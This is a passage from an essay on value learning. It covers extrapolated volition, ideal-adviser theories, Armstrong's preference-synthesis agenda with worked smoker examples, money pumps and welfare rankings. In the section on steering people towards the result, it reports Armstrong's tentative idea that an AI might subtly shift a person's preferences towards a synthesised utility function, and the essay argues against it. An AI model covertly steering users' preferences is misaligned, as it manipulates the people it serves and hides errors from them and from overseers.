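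Others have expected more of extrapolation. In the LessWrong discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, one participant says its purpose is to untangle a person's values and build a coherent system from them, "if possible". Whether this is possible depends on how the person's values conflict.

More knowledge may change nothing for the person who resolves at bedtime to exercise and then stays in bed, since she already knows that exercise is good for her. With more thought, she might learn to foresee the lapse and put the alarm clock across the room, which would make her sophisticated rather than naive. But the AI would still not know whether to serve her bedtime preference or her morning one.

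That leaves her wishes about herself. If she still wishes at six in the morning that she were someone who got up, her case resembles Fred's and extrapolation favours exercise. But at six she may instead wish that she were less hard on herself, which leads to a different improved version of her than her wish from the night before. Yudkowsky also says that a person's volition should include only the desires that person would want included, but she would choose different desires at night and in the morning.

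He saw a related circularity. An AI cannot work out which definition of wisdom someone would choose if she were wiser, because it doesn't yet know what "wiser" means. It has to start with her present judgement and improve it in stages. If her judgement about herself reverses every night, the designer has to choose whether to start with her daytime or night-time judgement.

Extrapolating further may make matters worse. Yudkowsky accepted that a wish to be a better person can either increase or reduce spread, because someone unsure what kind of person to become is unsure about everything that follows from it. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *CEV* argues that further extrapolation makes coherence harder, since people differ so widely in who they wish to be. The comment is about humanity, but one person can also hold incompatible ideals.

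A single person's volition may be harder to extrapolate than a population's. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might predict some of humanity's collective wishes far more reliably than those of any individual. Errors in modelling individuals can partly cancel out across billions of people.

When muddle and spread are too great, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or shuts down safely. He called forcing a confident answer out of an inadequate procedure "a huge no-no". The rule makes sense for an AI that might remake the world, but an assistant that followed it could not advise a person whose wishes about herself reverse overnight.

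### Advisers who know everything

Philosophers had developed similar ideas in the 1980s and 1990s as theories of what is good for a person or what she has reason to do. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so Railton concludes that drinking them is in Lonnie's interest.

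Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, which may differ from what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. Michael Smith explains why this difference matters in *Internal Reasons* (1995), using an example from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost badly and is furious. If he were perfectly rational, he would cross the court and shake his opponent's hand. But if he crosses the court while this angry, he will hit his opponent with his racket, so a rational adviser who knew this would tell him to leave.

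Advice of this kind can account for future lapses. A version of Alice who felt no temptation would walk past the doughnut shop herself, but if she were advising the real Alice and wanted her to reach the cafe, she would recommend Beth's detour.

Smith also required more of the ideal self than Railton did. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has worked her desires into a more coherent and unified set. Consistency is therefore part of the definition of the ideal self. But a person can become consistent in more than one way, by giving up either the exercise or the lie-in. Smith ruled out two equally rational outcomes only by claiming that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. That claim is a hope about where argument leads, and he offered no procedure for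 reaching such agreement.

### Sobel's and Rosati's objections

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that any adviser could compare the lives open to a person. Reading about a life does not show what it is like to live it, so the adviser would have to experience each one. If she lived them in turn and remembered them all, her memories would change how she experienced the later ones. Someone who remembers years in a big city, for example, cannot find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never considered living any other way. Sobel therefore considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. She would then judge the lives from a standpoint that belongs to none of them, and he saw no reason to trust her verdict over the views she held while living each one.

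Connie Rosati made a similar argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What someone can appreciate depends on her character, and no single character can appreciate everything. A person timid enough to find comfort in a sheltered life may be unable to feel the appeal of a dangerous one. An adviser who had taken in all these perspectives would no longer be recognisably the same person, so it is unclear why the real person should care what the adviser recommends. Sobel added that the adviser might see an ordinary human life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and think the person better off dead.

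The order of learning is a further difficulty. Each life someone lives, or even each argument she hears, changes her before she meets the next. Two advisers could therefore give different advice because they learned the same information in different orders.

The problem of comparison is least serious for small decisions. Lonnie-Plus needs to know about milk and dehydration, but not what it is like to be a monk. Most questions people ask an assistant are about small decisions like this. But the objection applies fully, and the reply fails, when someone asks which career to pursue or whether to have children.

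In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati herself suggested a remedy for the problem of authority. She proposed that what someone would want under ideal conditions bears on her good only if she would care about it now, when thinking calmly and not overlooking obvious information. This gives the real person a veto over the ideal one. For a recurring reversal, though, requiring calm already favors one side, because it gives the veto to the person at bedtime rather than the person in the warm bed.

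David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asked why anyone who thinks a person's good depends on her attitudes should replace her real attitudes with hypothetical ones. Sobel, who by then defended a theory of this type, answered in 2009 that information lets a person respond to an option as it really is. That is a convincing reason to correct Fred's belief about the boxes, but a weaker reason to change what he is like.

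### Seven versions of Armstrong

Even if the real person has to approve each change, the changes may add up to something she would reject. Stuart Armstrong illustrates this in the LessWrong post *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death* by imagining his own volition being extrapolated.

| Version | What he decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To become more altruistic | He wants to value other people more |
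| 2 | To be perfectly altruistic towards humans and care more about animals | He wants to be more altruistic still |
| 3 | To care equally about all sentient creatures | He wonders why humans should count for more than animals |
| 4 | To care about all living things | Sentience has no clear definition and seems arbitrary |
| 5 | To value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty | The boundary of life is unclear too, as with viruses |
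| 6 | To value everything | There may be beauty in anything |
| 7 | To destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis | Animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks |

Each version of the person approves of the next, but the first is appalled by the last. Like the stamp collector's preferences, approval here is not transitive. If a system checks each change only with the version just before it, the system can reach an endpoint that the original person would never have accepted.

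Armstrong doesn't think Armstrong 7 gains any authority from having values that grew out of the original ones along a path the original Armstrong wanted to follow. Torture could probably make Armstrong accept any values, so he sees no reason to adopt values just because they developed from his own. Now that he knows where his wish for more altruism might lead, he would revise it. He doesn't claim that such drift is inevitable, but he wants his initial values to prevail when there is a large conflict. In later work, he made meta-preferences inputs to a formula.

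Several people who replied to the post blamed the reasoning in the individual steps. A vague boundary between the living and the non-living does not make everything equally valuable, and a more intelligent Armstrong would presumably notice. This criticism of the example is fair, but it relies on someone being able to recognise a bad step. In another reply, an imagined AI asks Armstrong to name the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. He says he isn't clever enough and asks it to make him a little cleverer. The AI agrees, and asks for a general rule for telling safe upgrades from unsafe ones.

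Others objected that Armstrong 1 has no right to reject a conclusion before hearing the arguments for it. One gave the example of an eighteenth-century man who refuses rights to black people because women would be next. Like Armstrong 1, he would be appalled by the endpoint, but he would be wrong to reject it. Giving the original person a veto would therefore block moral improvement as well as corruption.

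The proposed safeguards all face this trade-off. A limit of two or three steps keeps the result close to the original person, but may stop the eighteenth-century man too soon. Letting Armstrong 7 try to persuade Armstrong 1 would allow for growth, but someone would have to judge whether the far more intelligent Armstrong 7 was persuading or manipulating him. One reply favoured reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts both their ordinary desires and their higher-level ideals until the two fit. Armstrong could then moderate his ideal of altruism when it clashed with his attachment to living things. This probably changes a person less than always altering desires to suit the ideals, though it can still have more than one possible result.

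### When the order of learning decides the result

Armstrong's chain follows a single path, so it doesn't show that different paths can lead to different preferences. Another reply to his post describes how they might. A hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about strangers, while a hundred stories of cruelty might make her care less, so whoever chooses what she hears first may determine what she ends up wanting.

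The order in which a person receives the same information can matter. Suppose her concern for strangers starts at 50 on a scale of 100. A story of kindness raises it by 10 and a story of cruelty lowers it by 10, but a story that goes against her current leaning has only half its effect. She ends at 55 if she hears the story of kindness first and at 45 if she hears the story of cruelty first.

| Order of the four stories | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
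|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, kind, cruel, cruel | 50 | 60 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| Cruel, cruel, kind, kind | 50 | 40 | 30 | 35 | 40 |

If she gives to charity whenever her concern is above 50, she gives after hearing the stories in one order and not in the other. A perfect reasoner who used Bayes' rule would reach the same beliefs whichever order she heard them in. A designer could therefore remove the order effect by giving the modelled person perfect reasoning. But order also shapes which experiences people come to love, and that influence is not an error to correct.

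Yudkowsky calls this spread. He proposed that the AI work out the different possible results and leave options open where they don't converge. If the person would favour an act after every reasonable order of learning, the AI can rely on that. If not, her present values don't settle the question. This answers the objection about order well, but the output is often a range of possible targets, and someone still has to decide which orders are reasonable.

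### A theorem about thinking before acting

None of these objections shows that people should stop reflecting on what they want. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that, under two conditions, a person can expect to gain by examining her values more closely before she acts. Decision theorists had already shown that, under certain standard assumptions, free information about facts cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni extend this result to uncertainty about one's own values.

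Suppose a person assigns a value of 10 to exercising tomorrow and 9 to staying in bed. Exercising could mean a run alone or a walk with a friend. She suspects that one of these would be worth 14 to her and the other 6, but hasn't thought about which. If she resolves to exercise without deciding how, she is equally likely to do either, so the plan is worth 10 on average. If she thinks about it first, she can pick the one worth 14.

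In general, let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will assign to the two versions after thinking, and let q be the probability that she would otherwise do the first. Then

expected value of max(u₁, u₂) > expected value of q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂ = her current value for the act

The equality on the right is what London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle, which requires that what she now thinks the act is worth equal what she expects to think it is worth after considering it carefully. The inequality needs the other condition, that she sees some chance that the two versions differ in value, because the better of two things is worth more than a mixture of both only if their values differ.

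Thinking also takes time. If each round of reflection is expected to bring a smaller gain than the last, she should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least as large as what she loses by spending the time on it. In the example, an hour's thought is not worthwhile if she loses more than 4 by spending the hour on it.

The theorem concerns someone clarifying commitments she already endorses. London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences, and their reflection principle excludes many of the cases that trouble value learning. At bedtime, a sophisticated person may value the exercise at 10 while foreseeing that by morning she will value it at 4. Because her present valuation differs from the one she expects to have, the theorem does not imply that she should leave the decision until morning. Nor does it imply that Armstrong 1 should continue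 reflecting if he can foresee where reflection will lead. If he cannot, the theorem's conditions may hold and he may expect to gain, yet still end up as Armstrong 7.

A second result in the paper applies more directly to inner conflict. Someone who values both honesty and compassion may be torn between telling a friend a painful truth and keeping quiet. On reflection, she might find a way of telling him that is both more honest and kinder than any alternative, and then she needn't decide how to weigh honesty against compassion. London and Mohseni prove that reflection has some chance of revealing such an option if her uncertainty leaves room for one. The result depends heavily on that condition, and the chance may be tiny. Still, an assistant should look for an option that satisfies both values before it favors one.

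### Flourishing and aspirations in 2026

Two papers from 2026 keep the idea that people's considered aims should count for more than their impulses, but neither asks an AI to work out a person's complete ideal self. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from universities and several AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Flourishing here includes health, meaning, character and close relationships, in proportions that vary with the person and the culture.

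They reject the idea that a system should impose a single ideal of the good life on its users. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals for her. Some users may prefer a system that simply follows instructions, and they should be able to have one.

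Consent answers part of Rosati's objection about authority, because the real person chooses the guidance. The system also doesn't have to predict what she would want after years of reflection. Timing is still a problem, since a user may authorise the guidance at bedtime and withdraw it at six in the morning.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further in overriding what people reward in the moment. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest AI but favour answers that flatter them, and that developers should build what people aspire to. They would train AI to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They also recommend research on systems that learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. This is close to the "knew more" condition in Yudkowsky's account.

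Kazeev and Phan fix the standards in advance and check them against outside evidence, such as whether forecasts come true, whereas Yudkowsky would derive them from people's extrapolated wishes. Fixing the standards prevents the kind of drift that produced Armstrong 7, at least for those standards. It also means that Kazeev and Phan's claim about what people aspire to rests on their own judgement, since they argue for it but ran no experiment in which people reflected and then chose.

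Kazeev and Phan do place one useful limit on acting for someone's own good by forbidding the system to lie, however good the result. A system that aimed only at good outcomes would learn to tell helpful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that a patient keeps taking it. Under their rule, the system may choose what to emphasize and when to say it, but only as an honest doctor could. A helper could therefore tell Fred that the diamond is in box B, but could not lie about what is in box A to talk him out of choosing it.

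The standards are of little help, however, when a person's own goals conflict. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as a good outcome, and that choosing among contested goals is a legitimate trade-off that their standards don't settle. An assistant can give the person in bed accurate information about both exercise and sleep, and she may believe all of it and still want at night to get up in the morning, then want to stay in bed when morning comes.

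## Armstrong's synthesis: combining partial preferences into one utility function

Extrapolation tries to settle a person's conflicts by imagining a better version of them. Armstrong's 2019 research agenda instead leaves the person much as they are and combines their conflicting preferences into one utility function. He distrusted repeated idealisation because of where it had led Armstrong 7, and he thought it worse to lose something a person values than to end up with an untidy function. He explained the scheme in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The agenda rests on arguments and toy models. Armstrong gave it about a 10% chance of working, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other methods.

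### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants, so Armstrong looked for preferences in people's mental models of situations. Within one of these small models, a person judges one outcome better than another, and Armstrong calls that judgement a partial preference. Someone planning to see a film, for example, would rather go with a friend than alone. The model contains the film, the two people and little else, so it leaves open what the person would want in other circumstances. Each partial preference also has a weight, which is how strongly the person feels about it.

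Armstrong admits that this definition is a normative assumption, since no natural fact requires anyone to count these judgements as preferences. But it does handle lies sensibly, because when people knowingly say something that differs from their internal model, the definition uses the internal model.

A system that reads these models has to know what a person's brain states stand for, which was the obstacle in the case of the poker player. Armstrong proposes to test each interpretation by prediction. If researchers think a pattern of neural firing means hunger, it should predict that the person will soon eat. If it predicts sex instead, they have misread it. The test works well for hunger but less well for a wish not to want something, because such a wish may have little effect on what the person does next.

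People have no ready judgement about most situations, so the system also has to work out what they would say if someone asked. But asking can create a preference the person didn't have before. Armstrong therefore counts only answers to short hypothetical questions, because a long description might sway the person. Some short questions are still strange, such as what to do if plants were conscious. He gives the answers to these less weight because the situations are far from anything the person has experienced.

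### From many judgements to one function

Armstrong sorts the partial preferences by what they are about. A wish for the economy to grow is about the world, a wish to believe only the truth is about one's identity, and a wish to be more generous is a meta-preference. People can also have preferences about the synthesis itself. A philosopher may want simple principles to count for more, and Armstrong lets that wish change the weights. But he does not accept a demand that the final function be simple, because that would dictate the result.

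The system then groups similar preferences and generalises them, so that a fear of being mugged in one alley becomes a dislike of violence and theft everywhere. Next it puts them on a common scale. This step is necessary because utility has no natural unit: doubling every number in a utility function leaves the ranking unchanged, but it doubles that function's influence when the system adds it to another. In the interview, Armstrong said that he was using mean-max normalisation, which gives the best outcome 1 and the average outcome 0:

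normalised score = (score − average score) / (best score − average score)

The system multiplies each normalised preference by its weight and adds the results. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises, because two preferences are rarely exact opposites. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

Armstrong combines identity preferences with a smooth minimum instead of a sum because he thinks they are more fragile. In a sum, a high score on one preference can make up for a zero on another. Suppose one way of life scores 10 for honesty and 0 for loyalty, and a second scores 4 for each. The sum favours the first by 10 to 8, but the minimum favours the second by 4 to 0. A smooth minimum is a softened version of the minimum. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong treats both formulas as attempts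 to describe how people trade off their preferences, and says the ideal is to copy how they actually do it.

Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. According to the summary in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the system starts with the highest level of meta-preferences and works down, updating its method after each level. Higher levels don't automatically override lower ones, so a vague desire to live up to some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. Preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish that all simple meta-preferences should count for less, remain an unsolved problem.

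### A smoker's craving, his health and his wish not to crave

Suppose a smoker can smoke a cigarette, chew nicotine gum or do neither. For relieving his craving, the three options score 9, 3 and 0. For his health, they score 0, 8 and 10. Relieving the craving has a weight of 3, and his health has a weight of 2.

The craving scores average 4, so mean-max normalisation turns them into 1 for the cigarette, −0.2 for gum and −0.8 for neither. The health scores average 6 and become −1.5, 0.5 and 1, in the same order. The total for gum is 3 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0.5 = 0.4, the total for the cigarette is 0 and the total for neither is −0.4, so the system should offer him gum.

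Another common scale gives the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. The craving scores are then 1, 0.33 and 0, and the health scores are 0, 0.8 and 1. Now the cigarette gets 3, gum 2.6 and neither 2, so the system should give him the cigarette, even though his feelings haven't changed. Mean-max normalisation divides by the gap between the best score and the average. For his health, that gap is small compared with the full range because two of the three options are healthy, so dividing by it magnifies the differences in health.

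The smoker also wishes he did not crave cigarettes, and this meta-preference lowers the weight of the craving. A mild wish might reduce the weight from 3 to 2, and a strong one might reduce it to 1.

| Weight of the craving | Scale | Cigarette | Gum | Neither | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average 0, best 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Gum |
| 3 | Worst 0, best 1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | Cigarette |
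| 2 | Average 0, best 1 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Gum |
| 2 | Worst 0, best 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | Gum |
| 1 | Average 0, best 1 | −2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Neither |
| 1 | Worst 0, best 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Neither |

With the wish included, the two scales agree. But the choice between gum and nothing now depends on how strong the wish is, so a system would have to measure that strength accurately.

Mean-max normalisation also makes the result depend on which outcomes are on the list. If we add a whole pack of cigarettes, which scores 8 for the craving (he would feel slightly sick) and −10 for his health, the original weights of 3 and 2 now give the single cigarette 2.5, gum 0, the pack −0.75 and neither −1.75. The system would never choose the pack, but adding it changes the choice from gum to a cigarette, because the pack lowers the average health score and one cigarette is then less bad by comparison.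 Armstrong wants each preference to cover all possible worlds, so that no option could be added later, but the average would then depend on how the designer counts those worlds.

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no scale with all the formal properties one would want, and that several seemed acceptable. He argues that small changes in the method should not matter much, because it aims for an adequate result. He compares someone split evenly between two theories of how to value populations with someone split 45 to 55. A powerful AI might build very different worlds for the two, but if the first world is acceptable, the second should be too. If a small change in the method led to disaster, he would conclude that the whole approach had failed.

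This standard is reasonable for an AI that might remake the world. It is less useful for helping the smoker choose between a cigarette and a piece of gum, since neither is close to disastrous.

The default weights do not favour long-term wishes. Armstrong's example is someone who wants to be thin and also wants a slice of cake. The system would count both desires, and would favour thinness only if the person's meta-preferences did, as he thinks they often do. The person's own judgement is supposed to settle such conflicts, with Armstrong's defaults filling the gaps. He made an exception when a critic objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. In those cases, he replied, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences, though someone other than the person would have to decide which cases those were.

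### Constructing a target

Armstrong speaks of constructing a person's utility function, whereas Evans wrote of recovering their true preferences. Armstrong doubts that each person has a unique utility function, and he points out that people who believe this have no method for finding it. A reader of the agenda concluded that, once the designers have fixed the procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" against which an AI could check its answer. Armstrong agreed, and gave this as one of his reasons for talking about synthesis.

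Armstrong has no right answers to compare a synthesis with, so he judges it by whether it avoids disasters, reflects the preferences that went into it, and stays close to the person who supplied them. The synthesis can override a person's starting preferences, since some of them rest on mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the system records the wishes for happiness and respect. If the relationship would bring neither, the system steers them away from it. Correcting the belief resembles what Yudkowsky did for Fred. But the system doesn't improve anyone's character, so a cruel person will get a cruel utility function.

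Armstrong defines the utility function for a person at one time, or over a short interval around it. People's preferences change, and other people or the AI can change them. If the system could count preferences from any date, it could gain by changing the person's preferences and then satisfying the new ones. Fixing the date removes that incentive and avoids the question of which future version of the person should count.

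For a recurring reversal, though, the choice of date decides the outcome. Suppose the smoker's craving has a weight of 3 in the evening and 1 in the morning, while his health always has a weight of 2. On the scale from worst to best, a cigarette ranks highest in the evening function, and having neither a cigarette nor gum ranks highest in the morning function. If the system averages the two, the craving's weight is 2 and gum ranks highest, though it was not the first choice at either time. That may be a good compromise, and averaging over a day at least treats both states alike. Armstrong accepts that no interval is perfect. A short one gives momentary urges too much influence, and a long one leaves more room for manipulation and drift.

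Hypothetical questions raise the same difficulty. On Sunday morning, someone can ask the smoker what he would want in a bar on Friday night. *Models of preferences in distant situations* separates his present judgement about Friday from the judgement he would reach in the bar. His present judgement accurately records what he prefers on Sunday, but it will change on Friday. An agenda that fixes the target at one time has to use the Sunday judgement.

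### Carrying a preference into new situations

Armstrong thought that standard machine learning could probably turn partial preferences into general ones. One reader disagreed, writing that he valued positive conscious experience but had no way of telling whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind that was having it. Until someone finds a way to tell, a program has nothing to generalise from, and the reader thought that finding one would take philosophy. Armstrong conceded that machine learning could not yet do this. He placed the difficulty in the earlier step of working out what a person's concepts refer to, but the philosophical problem is no easier there.

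More ordinary preferences have the same problem. A man who resolved in 1995 to stop smoking had never heard of e-cigarettes. Vaping might partly satisfy his resolution if he made it to protect his lungs, but would violate it if he made it to stop depending on nicotine. He may never have separated the two reasons, because both applied to every cigarette he had known. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that contradictory and changeable values were relatively easy to handle, and that the hard cases were those where people had never formed a preference. He took up this problem in later work. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he discussed how an AI might extend a concept sensibly, for instance when deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

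### Steering people towards the result

Armstrong expected almost anyone to reject the function synthesised for them, whatever it contained, because people are reluctant to let others judge their morality. He could find no way to include this reluctance in the function, since it amounts to preferring any function that the process did not produce. As a remedy, he suggested involving the person in the construction. He also suggested, tentatively, that designers who were confident that the function was safe might want the AI to shift the person's preferences subtly towards it.

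A reader asked why anyone would want that. Armstrong answered that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that someone told what the AI had concluded about their preferences would probably insist on slightly different ones. A further comment proposed letting people change the function whenever they liked. They might learn over time that changing it on a whim served them badly, but if they caught the AI manipulating them, they would rebel more and trust it less.

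That criticism concerns what happens if people find out. Secret steering would do damage even if nobody noticed, because there are no true preferences to check a synthesis against, and the person's reaction is one of the few signs that it has gone wrong. When the smoker says that gum is not what he wants, he may be contrary, or the designer may have chosen the wrong scale. If the AI softens his objection, nobody can tell which. Secret steering also defeats the purpose of the short questions, which were meant to stop the system from creating the preferences it reports.

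### What the money pump proves

Armstrong knows that people do not have utility functions. His main reason for building one anyway is that people with inconsistent preferences lose value, and their preferences tend to drift. Suppose a smoker planning his evening prefers one cigarette to none, a whole pack to one, and none to a whole pack. A trader can exploit him like the stamp collector. At 50 cents a switch, going from none to one, to the pack and back to none costs him $1.50.

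Armstrong concedes that real people notice when they are trading in circles. In his example, someone swaps chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, but soon stops because they can see that going round the circle is ridiculous. The smoker could protect himself by refusing to return to any plan he has already given up. He would then pay for at most two switches, even without a utility function.

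But where he ended up would depend on where he started. If he began with none, he would end with the pack. If he began with one, he would end with none, and if he began with the pack, he would end with one. Armstrong gives this as a further reason for a utility function, because without one, what people end up with depends on the order in which they meet their options. This is a better argument than the one about lost money because it still applies when the smoker takes his precaution.

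Neither argument says which function to adopt. The smoker can break his cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences, which leaves three possible rankings:

- the pack, then one cigarette, then none
- one cigarette, then none, then the pack
- none, then the pack, then one cigarette

The rankings all protect him completely from the trader and change his original preferences equally little, but each puts a different plan at the top. A tobacco company and a doctor could both make him consistent while choosing different rankings. A designer needs the weights and meta-preferences to choose between their answers, and the money pump does not provide them.

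The argument also depends on how the designer describes the outcomes. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that a utility function can represent almost any preferences, even absurdly inconsistent ones, if its value can depend on what the person has seen and in what order. The blogger niplav (2023) notes that if the outcomes are whole histories of the universe, every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. On that description, the smoker is spending his money on an evening of switching plans, which he might enjoy, rather than losing it.

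The money pump argument therefore works only once someone has decided which outcomes count as the same. One reader of the agenda asked what the function takes as its input, and whether that includes the AI's internal state. Armstrong's function covers states of the world and of the person, including their history, because people care about things such as not speaking ill of the dead. That broad domain is right for capturing what people value, but it makes it harder to call anyone's preferences inconsistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that people or AI systems ought to maximise expected utility at all, partly because some values may not be comparable.

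### Repairing inconsistent preferences by computer

If a designer wants a consistent ranking, a program could look for the one that changes the person's preferences least. niplav studied two ways of doing this, using the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for convenience without endorsing them as an ideal. The approach borrows from voting theory, where researchers compare methods by the conditions they satisfy. Binder likewise treats conflict among a person's values as a social choice problem, in which each value corresponds to a ranking and the person has to combine the rankings.

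niplav represents preferences among definite options as a diagram, with an arrow from each preferred option to the one it beats. A consistent ranking has one arrow between every two options and no loops. For preferences among gambles, niplav gives each arrow a strength as well. This second representation cannot capture everything. Someone might prefer a 75% chance of a prize to a 25% chance, but prefer a 30% chance to a 70% chance, and no single strength on one arrow can record both.

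One repair method changes as few arrows as possible. For the smoker, it returns the three rankings listed above, because each requires reversing only one arrow. The other method, HodgeRank, scores every option so that the differences between scores match the arrows as closely as possible. If the smoker's three preferences are equally strong, all three plans get the same score.

The two methods can give different answers when the preferences differ in strength. Suppose the smoker prefers one cigarette to none by 2 points, the pack to one by 1, and none to the pack by 6. When every pair has been compared, HodgeRank scores each plan by adding up its margins over the others and dividing by the number of plans. Smoking none scores (6 − 2)/3 = 1.33, smoking one scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, and smoking the pack scores (1 − 6)/3 = −1.67. HodgeRank therefore puts smoking none first and reverses two of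 his three preferences to keep the strongest. The other method ignores strength and reverses at most one. The result again depends on good measurements of how strongly the smoker feels.

niplav compared the two methods on seven criteria.

| Criterion | Fewest changes | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| Can produce every consistent ranking | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves a consistent ranking alone | Yes | Yes |
| Runs in a practical time with many options | No known way | Yes |
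| Gives a single answer | No | Yes, if ties are allowed |
| Gives a manageable number of answers | No | Yes, if ties are allowed |
| Keeps each consistent part of the preferences in at least one answer | No | No |
| Keeps a group of options on top if each beats everything outside it | Yes | Probably |

The "probably" is a conjecture. It held for every diagram of up to five options and for random samples with up to thirteen.

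The sixth criterion is attractive because someone may have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products but not among foods in general, and a repair should not disturb the consistent ones. niplav proved that no method can satisfy this criterion and also guarantee a manageable number of rankings. In the smoker's loop, each of the three preferences is a consistent part, but no ranking can contain all three, so a method that keeps every part has to return at least two rankings. When n loops are stacked in order of preference, a consistent part consists of one preference from each loop, so there are 3ⁿ parts. A single ranking can contain at most 2ⁿ of them, so the method needs at least 1.5ⁿ rankings, which is 58 for ten loops and more than 3,300 for twenty. The criterion also rules out a practical running time, since the program would have to list every ranking.

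niplav observes that, in this example, the consistent parts have a short description even though there are so many of them. A program can record the three preferences in each loop, together with the order of the loops. For twenty loops that is sixty preferences, fewer than the number of rankings it would otherwise have to print, and it keeps every one of the preferences the person started with.

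## Bernheim and Rangel's welfare ranking: leaving conflicting choices unranked

A designer who keeps all the smoker's conflicting preferences still has to decide when one outcome is better for him than another. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a cautious rule for economists who evaluate policies. Under this rule, economists rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, and they leave options unranked where the person's choices conflict.

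Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't require settling whether the person has a true utility function. They hold that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whatever produced them, so a choice made at the door of the doughnut shop has the same authority as the lunch plan the person made an hour earlier. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, treated choices as evidence of hidden utilities, and Hausman treated preferences as evidence of what is good for someone.

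### What makes up a choice situation

A choice situation has two parts. One is the menu X of available options. The other is an ancillary condition d, meaning a circumstance that may affect what the person picks but that an outside evaluator does not count as part of the outcome. The time of choosing is an ancillary condition, and so are the order of the options and the choice of a default. If C(X, d) stands for whatever the person is willing to choose in that situation, then

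x ranks above y if, in every situation (X, d) whose menu includes both, y is not in C(X, d)

The ranking depends on where the evaluator draws the line between conditions and outcomes. Bernheim and Rangel would treat hunger as part of the outcome. The time of choosing is a harder case, but they treat it as a condition and accept that Alice's choices conflict, because otherwise her choices could not guide an assistant that chose for her. If the time were part of the outcome, a doughnut she chooses at the door and one she chooses in advance would be different goods, and her choices would never conflict. But by the same reasoning, a doughnut chosen by the assistant would be a third good, so her own choices would not apply to it.

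### 100 on day 30 or more on day 31

Take a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day and can have 100 on day 30 or a larger amount X on day 31. Suppose the situations that count are single, binding choices between the two, made on any day from 0 to 30. When the 100 is D days away, the person takes X if

X > 100 × (2 + D) / (1 + D)

On day 0 the limit is about 103, and by day 30 it has risen to 200.

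| X | Choice on day 0 | Choice on day 30 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | The 100 | The 100 | The 100 is above X |
| 110 | X | The 100 | None |
| 150 | X | The 100 | None |
| 210 | X | X | X is above the 100 |

Every amount between about 103 and 200 is unranked against the 100. This range is wide because the person is very impatient, and with k = 0.01 it would run only from 100.77 to 101. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their ranking approaches the ordinary economic one as a person's inconsistencies shrink, so a designer who adopts it loses little if people are nearly consistent.

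If X is 150, the ranking gives an assistant no basis for choosing between the two offers, and each obvious fallback favours one of them. If the assistant asks the person on day 0 and acts on the answer, they get the 150. If it waits until day 30 to ask, or keeps both offers open until then, they take the 100. A designer who wants the assistant to ask must therefore also decide when it should ask. The ranking can still rule out some offers. If there is also an offer of 140 on day 31, the assistant can drop it, because the person would never take it while the 150 was available.

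### Why the ranking has gaps but no loops

Bernheim and Rangel's ranking can leave options unranked and may not be transitive, but it cannot contain a cycle. The smoker prefers one cigarette to none, none to a whole pack, and a whole pack to one cigarette. Suppose he smokes one cigarette when he can have any of the three. Smoking one then ranks above smoking none, because he never chooses none when he could have one. Smoking none ranks above smoking the pack, because he never chooses the pack when he could have none. One cigarette and the pack are unranked, because he chooses the pack when those are his only options but one cigarette when all three are available.

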